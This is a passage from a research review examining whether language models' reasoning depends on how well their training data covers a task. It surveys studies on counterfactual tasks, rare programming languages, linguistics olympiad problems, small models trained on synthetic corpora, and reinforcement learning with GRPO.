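Changing the prompt gives better evidence. Average accuracy was 31.9% with a plain prompt, 33.9% when the prompt supplied the complete list, and 34.1% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. It rose to 46.8% when the prompt did both. Supplying the facts therefore helped, but mainly when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and even then more than half the answers were wrong. Zhang and colleagues also examined 100 errors by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 65% with step-by-step prompting. They attributed 42 to missing knowledge,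 38 to misapplying knowledge and 17 to failing to recognise what the question required.

*CultureForest* (2026) applies a similar separation to everyday customs in 53 countries. Each question depends on three norms, such as those for greetings or business meetings. A model counted as knowing a norm if it accepted the norm as true and rejected its negation. When models had to judge each of four possible behaviours separately, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the leading models but the lowest coverage.

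That result is easy to overstate, because GPT-5.2 led Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a percentage point (53.3% to 52.8%). "Coverage" here means what a model can confirm when quizzed, which may differ from what its corpus contained. Each leading model was also more accurate on questions where it knew most of the norms. The reversal shows that differences in how well models use knowledge can outweigh differences in how much they have. This matters for Chollet and colleagues' claim, because a failure on a thinly covered subject is not enough to show that coverage was the cause.

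### Secret corpora and reasoning models

For models with secret training data, researchers estimate frequencies from public text. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3, and Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, used online resources to estimate how common whole sentences are. This is probably reasonable for well-known facts. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public corpora, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for 2,000 people, places, products and other entities, frequency in an open pretraining corpus correlated strongly with Wikipedia page views. Models' judgements of popularity followed corpus frequency more closely than page views, so using page views as a substitute loses some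 information.

Web corpus statistics are a far less reliable guide to training data that is not on the web, such as the practice problems that developers generate for reasoning models. A task that looks rare online may therefore be common in a model's later training.

This complicates the one notable frequency test of a reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran some of their earlier tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The probability of the answer still affected accuracy, which ranged on the cipher from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The frequency of the task mattered much less. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions, and a difference appeared only when the tasks were made harder.

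Task rarity affected the length of o1's reasoning even when it barely affected accuracy. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second task, which is rarer. These results could mean that o1 learned a more general procedure or that OpenAI trained it on many puzzles of this kind. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither its pretraining corpus nor its later training data is public.

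No published study appears to have compared corpus counts with the accuracy of a current reasoning model. Such a study would need a model whose developer had released both the pretraining text and the problems used in reinforcement learning. It would also need to count solution procedures as well as names and numbers.

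## Familiar tasks with changed rules, and unfamiliar languages

Researchers can test how much a model depends on familiar material even if they can't see its training data. They take a task the model does well, change it so that the usual answers are wrong but the reasoning steps stay the same, and measure how far accuracy drops. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about as well as before, if the changed task is no harder.

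### Counterfactual tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied this design to eleven tasks. They describe a task as a function $f_w$ that turns an input into an output under a "world" $w$, a set of conditions such as the number base. The default world is the one assumed in most text. A counterfactual task keeps the function but changes the world, for example from base 10 to base 9.

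A model might fail simply because it ignored the new conditions, so each task came with an easier comprehension check. The base 9 check asked for the number after a given one, and GPT-4 got 90% right. In the chess task, which swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, GPT-4 always identified the pieces' positions correctly. When prompted to reason step by step, its accuracy on the main tasks was as follows.

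| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Predicting what a Python program prints | Positions in lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100% | 61% |
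| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 could barely do the changed version at all.

These results are for GPT-4, a model from early 2023, and even then much of the drop in arithmetic was reversible. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained, but it had shrunk from about 60 points to 11.5 without any change to the model's parameters. GPT-4 must therefore already have had most of what it needed to add in base 9.

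The main objection to the design is that changing a task's rules may also make the task inherently harder. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty, and that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. Their best reply is that GPT-4 scored higher in bases that programmers use often (60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16) than in bases that hardly anyone uses (39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11). Base 16 needs six extra digit symbols and a much larger addition table, so we would expect it to be the hardest if only inherent difficulty mattered.

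Another of their arguments is weaker. They took it as a sign of memorisation that GPT-4's accuracy declined more slowly in base 10 than in base 9 as the numbers got longer. With four-digit numbers, accuracy was still 83.4% in base 10 but only 14.6% in base 9. But independent errors in each column would produce almost the same fall in base 9. Accuracy there was 38.6% with two-digit numbers, and squaring that for twice as many columns gives 14.9%. The same calculation gives 96% for base 10, so GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell faster than independent errors would imply.

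Later tests of logic found smaller gaps, though on different problems. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) compared arguments that agree with common knowledge with arguments that contradict it, and found an average difference of 14 points across eleven models, including the reasoning model o3-mini. The gap was about the same for short and long chains of reasoning, which the paper cites as evidence that complexity is not the cause. But the gap did vary with the difficulty of the argument's form. It was minimal for the simplest forms and above 30 points for two forms that involve negation.

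Reasoning models also did better with altered chess positions, at least in pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on counting the pieces in images of modified starting positions. Three reasoning models each scored above 26%, and two models without such reasoning scored below 10%. The models may have made some of these errors because they misperceived the board.

### New rules in the prompt

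A researcher can also write new rules and include them in the prompt, rather than alter a known task. Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote 125 such rules for *KOR-Bench*, in five categories, with ten problems per rule. GPT-4o solved 58.0% of the problems, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 72.9%.

o1-preview and GPT-4o were about equally good at using newly defined arithmetic symbols (88.8% and 86.0%) and at answering questions about fictional worlds (92.8% and 92.0%). Most of o1-preview's lead came from ciphers (82.8% and 42.8%) and puzzles (36.8% and 16.8%). The rules were new in every category, so newness can't explain why some were harder. Ciphers require many exact steps in a row and puzzles require searching through possibilities, and a longer chain of thought helps with both.

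*KOR-Bench* doesn't pair each problem with a familiar version, so it doesn't measure how much performance drops when the rules are unfamiliar. Ma and colleagues also adapted their rules from existing ciphers, puzzles and logic textbooks, so pretraining corpora probably contained similar procedures even if they didn't contain the exact rules.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can set the same problem in a common language and a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The five rare languages were invented mainly as curiosities. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. GitHub,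 the main public site for code, had about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays.

Each prompt included the language's full documentation, but no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any rare language. Adding three solved examples raised the share of problems solved by less than a percentage point on average. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models lacked basic familiarity with the languages and that feedback could not make up for this lack.

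A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) overturned much of their own earlier conclusion in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They set the same problems in four of the languages, but ran the models in a harness that let them edit files, test programs without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. Files from earlier problems stayed available. Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

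| What GPT-5.4 had | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 2.5% | 8.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Up to five rounds of feedback from running the program | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Files, unlimited test runs and three submissions | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model's pretraining was the same in every row, so pretraining can't have set the limit in the first three. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models mostly wrote Python programs that produced the code, rather than writing the rare language by hand. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. The generator can name memory cells and reuse working parts, whereas someone writing Brainfuck directly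 has to keep track of every cell.

When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. Chollet and colleagues' claim can fairly be defended on the grounds that the models solved the problems by moving them into Python, which their training covers extremely well, and using the interpreter as a verifier. This fits both conditions for automation. It also makes coverage a much looser requirement, since a model with documentation and test runs can use a well-covered language to solve problems in a thinly covered one. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, about six times its best score in the earlier study.

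Describing the strategy in the prompt did not help weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a description of how to build a generator, but 64 when it received a library of generator parts that contained no solved problems. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 4 without the description, 3 with it, and 7 with the library. Similarly, extra test runs helped Opus 4.6, but Haiku still scored near the bottom. It seems that Sonnet could not build the parts and Haiku could not combine them.

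The objection about difficulty is strong here. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are deliberately awkward and call this a more important cause of failure than rarity. The second study supports them. Brainfuck has 16 times as many GitHub projects as Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks. Yet Sonnet 4.6 solved 100% of the problems in Whitespace and 15% in Brainfuck, and Haiku 4.5 solved 81% and 5%. If rarity alone caused the failures, both models would have done better in Brainfuck. The contrast between 100% in Python and 11% in a rare language is therefore weak evidence about coverage by itself.

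### Invented languages and disguised spelling

With human languages, it is easier to identify what knowledge is missing. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) had twelve models translate 21 invented languages. Some, such as Interlingua, take their words from existing languages, while others, such as Klingon, have made-up vocabularies. The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how much it overlapped with a reference translation. When translating into English, open models averaged 35.2 on the languages with borrowed words and 14.5 on those with made-up words.

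More exposure in pretraining was associated with better scores only for the languages with borrowed words. Supplying dictionary entries helped more with the made-up vocabularies, raising Qwen3.5-9B's score by 9.8 points, compared with 5.1 for the languages with borrowed words. This would be expected if the models lacked vocabulary. Nobody can translate a sentence without knowing or being told what its words mean, so low scores here result from missing facts and are little evidence about reasoning.

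Linguistics olympiad puzzles avoid this problem because they contain everything needed to solve them. Each puzzle gives a few sentences in an obscure language with translations, and contestants, who are school students, work out the grammar and translate new sentences. But a model that learned the language in training can skip this reasoning, so for *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised 82 problems from the UK olympiad by systematically replacing letters.

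The replacements had to preserve the patterns that solvers need to find. For example, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" has four forms, and its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it. Replacing vowels at random would destroy this pattern, so the replacements keep the related vowels paired. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved every problem.

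The best scores fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the disguised ones. The drop was especially large for well-documented languages, averaging 0.59 for a Japanese problem and 0.57 for an Italian one. Recalled answers can't fully explain this, because models tested on five problems not yet published online showed a similar drop. When the prompt left out information needed to solve the questions, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original ones correctly, but only 2% of the disguised ones.

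Khouja and colleagues then tested the same change on people, which few studies of this kind have done. They randomly assigned 172 people to original or disguised versions of six fairly easy problems. Those given the disguised versions scored 5.7 points lower. Models on average lost 8.6 points on these six problems, but reasoning models lost only 5.8, about the same as people.

The disguise takes no knowledge away from people who have never studied the language, so their drop in score roughly estimates how much harder the strange spelling makes a problem. Subtracting it from the models' drop leaves an estimated effect of lost knowledge of about three points for models in general and practically nothing for reasoning models. That estimate may not apply to the harder problems, which the trial did not include and where knowledge of widely spoken languages made more difference to the models.

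### The IOL-AI Challenge

In 2026 the organisers of the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL) let researchers test models on that year's problems before they were published. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) ran 15 large and mid-sized models on the five individual problems and held an open competition for small systems. Jury members graded five of the resulting sets of answers, including the explanations, under the same rules as for the 255 human contestants.

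Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above the lowest gold-medal score of 70.0, and would have finished fourth. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The researchers used the official solutions to pick the best answers from four mid-sized open models. Together, those answers earned 20.3 points, less than the median contestant's score. Two small systems from the competition scored 5.9 and 2.5. Some teams had trained such systems on past puzzles but saw no gain.

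The five problems were about Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye (from Papua New Guinea), Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo. All five languages have short English Wikipedia articles. Two large public web collections contain text in Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, but less than a megabyte of each. Opus 4.8 did worst on the Yélî Dnye problem, even though that language has a larger web presence than most of the others.

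Sánchez and colleagues used four-option multiple-choice questions to test what nine models already knew about the languages. The models correctly answered 73% to 94% of the questions about the languages' background and identified real words from the languages 38% to 75% of the time. Guessing would score 25%, so they had some prior knowledge. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Opus 4.8 on these questions, averaging 83.0% to Opus's 68.7%, and worse on the olympiad problems, where it scored 52.2 to Opus's 75.1 on the automatic score.

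Across the nine models, the correlation between prior knowledge and olympiad score was 0.38. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and the true value could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. A positive correlation would also be hard to interpret, because larger models tend both to know more and to reason better.

In a better test, the researchers removed each language's name and background from the problems and ran seven models again. Five models lost points and two gained, with an average loss of about 2.6 points. Opus 4.8 fell from 60.1 to 57.2, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 55.8 to 50.2, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 39.4 to 46.8. Some models' scores are lower here because the researchers did not correct badly formatted answers. No single model's change was statistically significant, but the uncertainty was often 10 points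 or more in either direction, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

The one clear effect was on Yélî Dnye, where scores fell by 5.8 points on average, partly because the name contains a clue. "Dnye" means "language", and one question asked about the phrase for "English language". A human contestant could use the same clue without knowing anything about Yélî Dnye.

A model may still recognise a language's words after its name is removed. The disguised spelling in *LINGOLY-TOO* prevents this, but nobody appears to have applied it to these five problems. Even so, less than a megabyte of text and a short encyclopedia article could hardly supply the answers to detailed questions about verb forms. The result is good evidence that a model can reason well about a language even when its training data contains very few facts about it.

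The models may still have learned the procedures for solving these problems in pretraining. Past olympiad problems, their solutions and linguistics textbooks are all available online, and Opus 4.8 and Gemini used technical terms from linguistics in their explanations. The medal-level scores are therefore compatible with the ARC Prize Foundation's later view that models need to have seen the relevant kind of reasoning. Human contestants also prepare by solving past problems, so the contest does not show that people can do without such practice.

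The jury noticed that human contestants tended to find one compact set of rules for a whole problem, while models often explained each question separately and sometimes contradicted themselves. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini began with a wrong theory of how colour words and nouns are related, then switched to the right one on a later question that was directly about how the colour words are formed. The researchers requested a separate explanation for each question, which may partly account for these inconsistencies. But some contestants found a past-tense marker in Komnzo that no model identified. Overall, the parts of the problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models, with a rank correlation of 0.57.

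## Models trained from scratch on fully known data

Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much Claude Opus 4.8 was trained on linguistics puzzles before it attempted the 2026 olympiad. Researchers avoid this problem by writing an entire corpus themselves and training a small model on nothing else. They can change one thing in the corpus, train a second model in the same way, and conclude that the change caused any difference between the models that is too large to be chance. In these experiments, coverage mostly means which procedures the corpus contains, because the researchers choose which kinds of solution to include.

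### Problems longer than any in training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built a corpus of arithmetic word problems for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL...*. For each problem, a program draws a dependency graph, in which every node is a quantity and every arrow means that calculating one quantity requires another. One node might be the number of lions in a zoo, another the number of elephants, and a third their total. The program then fills in numbers and turns the graph into a story about a zoo, a school system or a film festival. They measure a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in its graph.

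The models had 100 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, including worked solutions. They then went through reinforcement learning on about 200,000 more problems. The researchers tested the models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved within 128 tries, and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved.

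Software converted each written solution back into a graph and accepted it only if every required quantity had the right value and was calculated from the right earlier quantities. This largely keeps lucky guesses out of the pass@128 results.

The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the problems it used. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems beyond the pretraining range. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any the model had trained on. Zhang and colleagues call the range from 11 to 14 operations the model's "edge of competence" because the base model usually fails there but sometimes succeeds. Training on problems with 7 to 10 operations improved the model little because it could already solve them. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations also stalled, since a model that never succeeds gets no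 reward to learn from.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that, on tasks covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the model already has. But the base model solved nearly all of these problems within 128 tries, so pass@128 could hardly rise under any method.

The gains on the longest problems are more informative. If coverage means probability, they count against the elicitation reading, because the base model had almost no chance of producing those solutions. If coverage means procedures, a defender of that reading can reply that the corpus contained every individual operation and many examples of chaining them.

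In another experiment, the researchers varied how many of the harder problems the pretraining corpus contained. More of them always led to better final results, as the graded reading predicts. Reinforcement learning added the most, more than 22 points on the longest problems, when the harder problems made up 20% of the corpus. It added less when there were almost none, because the model had learned too little about them in pretraining, and less when there were many more, because pretraining had already produced most of the improvement.

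### Moving a known procedure to a new setting

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model can transfer a procedure between settings. The pretraining data contained zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations, but only two-operation problems about schools. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all lengths. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models still failed on longer school problems after reinforcement learning. At 1%, they succeeded on school problems with up to 20 operations. The pretraining data had no long school problems, so the models must have applied what they had learned from the zoo problems.

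One per cent of this corpus is still about 100 million tokens. The threshold depends on the type of example. In a further test, 0.1% was enough when the school problems covered the full range of lengths, and some transfer occurred even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

The failure at 0% may be partly due to missing facts. The stories leave some relations unstated, for example that a city's total number of schools is the sum of its elementary, high and medical schools. A model cannot learn this if its training data contains nothing about schools. People and models trained on web text would have learned it elsewhere, so the 1% figure is unlikely to apply to them.

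### Knowing the parts without the whole

Having every component of a solution isn't always enough to solve a problem. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The second adds 3 to the leading digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. The models had already undergone ordinary pretraining, so only their later training data is fully known.

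All three models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 new problems that combined the two, even with 64 tries per problem. Reinforcement learning had no effect on two of the models but raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 48% on a single try. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

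Worked examples of combinations made a large difference. After 300 of them, Qwen3-1.7B solved 75% of the problems on a single try, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99%. This agrees with the theoretical results on sampling, in which progress depends on the probability of a complete solution. It is also hard to measure coverage by testing skills separately, because some of Qu's models learned the second operation only within combinations. They later used it there successfully but scored almost zero when asked to do it alone.

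Developers often supply such examples in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict text from a narrower selection. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations in both. Devoting 80% to mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, devoting 80% to reinforcement learning worked better. Combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by up to 10.8% on these longest problems, though with larger amounts of computation, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128.

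### Strategies that were not in the corpus

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the longer solutions were still made of familiar steps. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) investigated whether a model could learn kinds of step that its corpus did not contain. The corpus came from a grammar in which letters stand for strings of other letters. For example, a might stand for bc, b for dff, and c for ae. An expansion replaces a letter with its string, and a contraction replaces the string with its letter. In pretraining, the model saw long chains of random steps, each a single expansion or contraction.

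During reinforcement learning, the model received a long string and had to reduce it to a single letter. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Answers could have at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one contraction at a time. The model therefore needed shortcuts, which the pretraining data did not contain.

The researchers knew every rule, so they could classify each shortcut. A *macro* contraction combines successive steps, as when `bae` becomes `a` directly (`ae` contracts to `c`, and `bc` to `a`). A *parallel* contraction makes independent replacements at once, as when `dffae` becomes `bc`. They counted these two as new strategies and called every other shortcut spurious because it broke the grammar's rules.

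The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries at each. After 32,768 failures, its average chance of success per try was probably below 1 in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 tries, although its training had included only the three easier levels. Macro contractions became common after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered ordinary ones by about step 12,500. Most of the later ones reused shortcuts the model had found earlier.

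A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but a large share of them were spurious. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by how the reinforcement learning algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Training makes the shortcut more likely if the following difference is positive, and less likely if it is negative:

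$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is ½ − 1 = −½. Reinforcement learning makes the shortcut rarer, while imitation makes it more common because it copies everything in the successes and ignores the failures.

The pretraining data also affected which strategies the model developed. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the corpus generator favoured contractions. With a weak preference, the model never reliably developed macro or parallel contractions, while with a strong preference both appeared earlier and more often.

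A stronger preference for contractions makes them both more frequent and more likely to follow one another. To separate the two effects, the researchers built another corpus with about as many contractions as one of the successful corpora but fewer in a row. A model trained on it did about as badly as one trained with no preference for contractions. Success therefore depended on sequences of contractions, which the model could later compress. Counting how often each step appears in a corpus, as most studies of corpus statistics do, would not have revealed this.

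If coverage means that the training data contains the exact procedure, these results contradict the strict reading, because the model learned valid steps that were absent from its training data. The results fit Chollet and colleagues' milder position well, since the new steps were short combinations of old ones and appeared only when the training data had prepared the model for them.

### The "mirage" experiments

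In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar design. They trained models from scratch to transform short strings of letters in two steps and write out the intermediate result. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA.

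Two operations make four possible two-step sequences. Models trained on three of these sequences got everything right when tested on the same three. On the fourth, only 0.01% of their complete solutions were correct, even though they had seen both operations in training. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

The models' written steps did not always match their answers. In one test, a model trained to apply the two different operations in one order had to apply them in reverse. Its final answer was always right, because the order does not affect the result, but its intermediate step was always wrong, because it still followed the order from training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought can look like logical inference while reproducing patterns from the training data.

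They also offer a theorem, which limits a model's average error on new problems:

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If the test problems are of a kind that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the worst possible error. The theorem then allows anything from perfect performance to complete failure, so it doesn't imply that reasoning must fail outside the training distribution.

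The experiments show that it can fail there, but their training data had very little variety. Training on three sequences, or on strings of only one length, does little to make a model learn a rule that covers the others. Zhang and colleagues' models trained on nine different lengths and many shapes of graph, and even before reinforcement learning they solved some problems longer than any in their training data. Variety probably explains much of the difference, though the two studies also differ in their tasks and definitions of success.

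The failures were also easy to fix. A model quickly learned the missing sequence when later training included examples of it at a rate of about 15 in every 100,000. The model may have needed direct examples of the sequence, or it may have already learned almost everything required. The result resembles Qu's finding that a few hundred worked combinations were enough for models that already knew the parts.

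### The same data, seen differently

Zhao and colleagues propose that whether chain-of-thought reasoning works depends on the gap between training and test data rather than on the model's architecture or size. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* provides evidence against part of this. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on the same calculations and varied only how much of each calculation the model had access to.

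The task was to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. An ordinary chain-of-thought model worked from everything written so far. A recursive model started a new text for each subproblem, worked only from that text, and passed the answer back. No calculation in training was longer than 595 tokens.

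| Length of the calculation, as a multiple of the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The chain-of-thought model was close to guessing on long calculations, since a random digit would be right about 10% of the time. The recursive model did well because even a long calculation consists mostly of subproblems like those in training. Its accuracy fell in the last row, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

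Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to a preference for simple rules. Suppose a learner sees every string of 0s and 1s up to four characters long and has to accept those with some 0s followed by an equal number of 1s. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so memorising these two may be simpler than learning to count, and it works until a longer string appears. A model that sees the whole calculation has more opportunities to find such shortcuts. To test this, they made an earlier result in the text match the final answer throughout training, then tested the models on problems where the two differed. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the earlier result as its answer 92.7% of the time, while the recursive model still got 87.3% right.

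They sum up the lesson as "coverage can hurt", but here "coverage" means the range of rules a model can express and the text it can read. Their result therefore doesn't show that a larger or more varied corpus would do harm, though it does show that a corpus alone doesn't determine how far a model generalises. But the recursive design had a considerable advantage because the training data already marked where each subproblem began and ended. In most real problems, finding a useful way to divide the work is part of the difficulty.

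### From small models to frontier systems

The numerical thresholds in these experiments are unlikely to hold for frontier systems. A model trained only on text about zoos and schools can supplement what it learns about schools only with what it learns about zoos, whereas a model trained on a web corpus can draw on many similar subjects. It is also unclear what would count as 1% coverage of a setting in such a corpus. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, and several researchers have looked for them in larger models.

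Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on their letter tasks and found similar failures. Small model size is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. But the fine-tuning data was as uniform as before, so the result doesn't show how these models would reason after more varied training.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their main experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about a hundred times larger than their own. The task was to simplify logical circuits, and the operations had meaningless names to limit the model's use of prior knowledge. The researchers first taught the model to remove one operation at a time, then used reinforcement learning with a limit on answer length. At four levels of difficulty beyond that limit, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 tries. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved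 any of them in 1,024 tries. Every new success used valid shortcuts.

The model also applied a shortcut that its training had never required, simplifying "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in 7 of the 9 circuits where this was possible. This resembles a shortcut it had learned, in which the expression in brackets is also always false. But the model never simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X in 11 opportunities, despite the fact that Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly included this standard law of logic, though under the usual names.

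Chess is a useful intermediate case because the data comes from people but researchers can still control it. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of some correct moves that had been unlikely, but also of some wrong moves.

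Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as "nearly absent" beforehand, but their cut-off was a 5% probability. A move with a 4% probability has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 16 tries. These moves were much easier to find than the solutions in the grammar experiment, so they are weaker evidence of new abilities.

The researchers found the same relationship in a language model with 1 billion parameters that they trained mostly on mathematical text. Versions with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and did better after it. The benefit of an intermediate stage also seems to carry over. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) used a stronger model to insert reasoning steps into ordinary pretraining text, and training on the result improved general reasoning both before and after the usual reinforcement learning. Both findings are consistent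 with the graded reading, but more pretraining adds facts, procedures and practice together, so we can't tell from the mathematical result which of them made the difference.

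## Reinforcement learning on pretrained models

In Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter-grammar experiment, reinforcement learning led to solutions that the base model had practically no chance of producing. But that model was tiny and pretrained only on strings of letters. A model pretrained on much of the web has already been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so RLVR may add less and mainly help the model use what it already learned. Researchers have tried to settle this by comparing open models before and after RLVR.

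### How group-based training works

Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives each answer in a group of attempts at the same problem a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not, then calculates an advantage for each answer i:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

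Here r_i is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ_r is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

A right answer is reinforced more strongly when right answers are rare in its group. If one answer in a group of eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If four of the eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1.

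If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The rewards for that problem have no effect on the model, just as when all eight answers are right. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues' small models learned most from problems at the edge of their competence.

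A problem without a reward signal can still become easier or harder during training, because updates from other problems change the same parameters.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that RLVR adds little comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared five base models with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. Four were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For programming and questions about images, they tested models that had already had some training between pretraining and RLVR.

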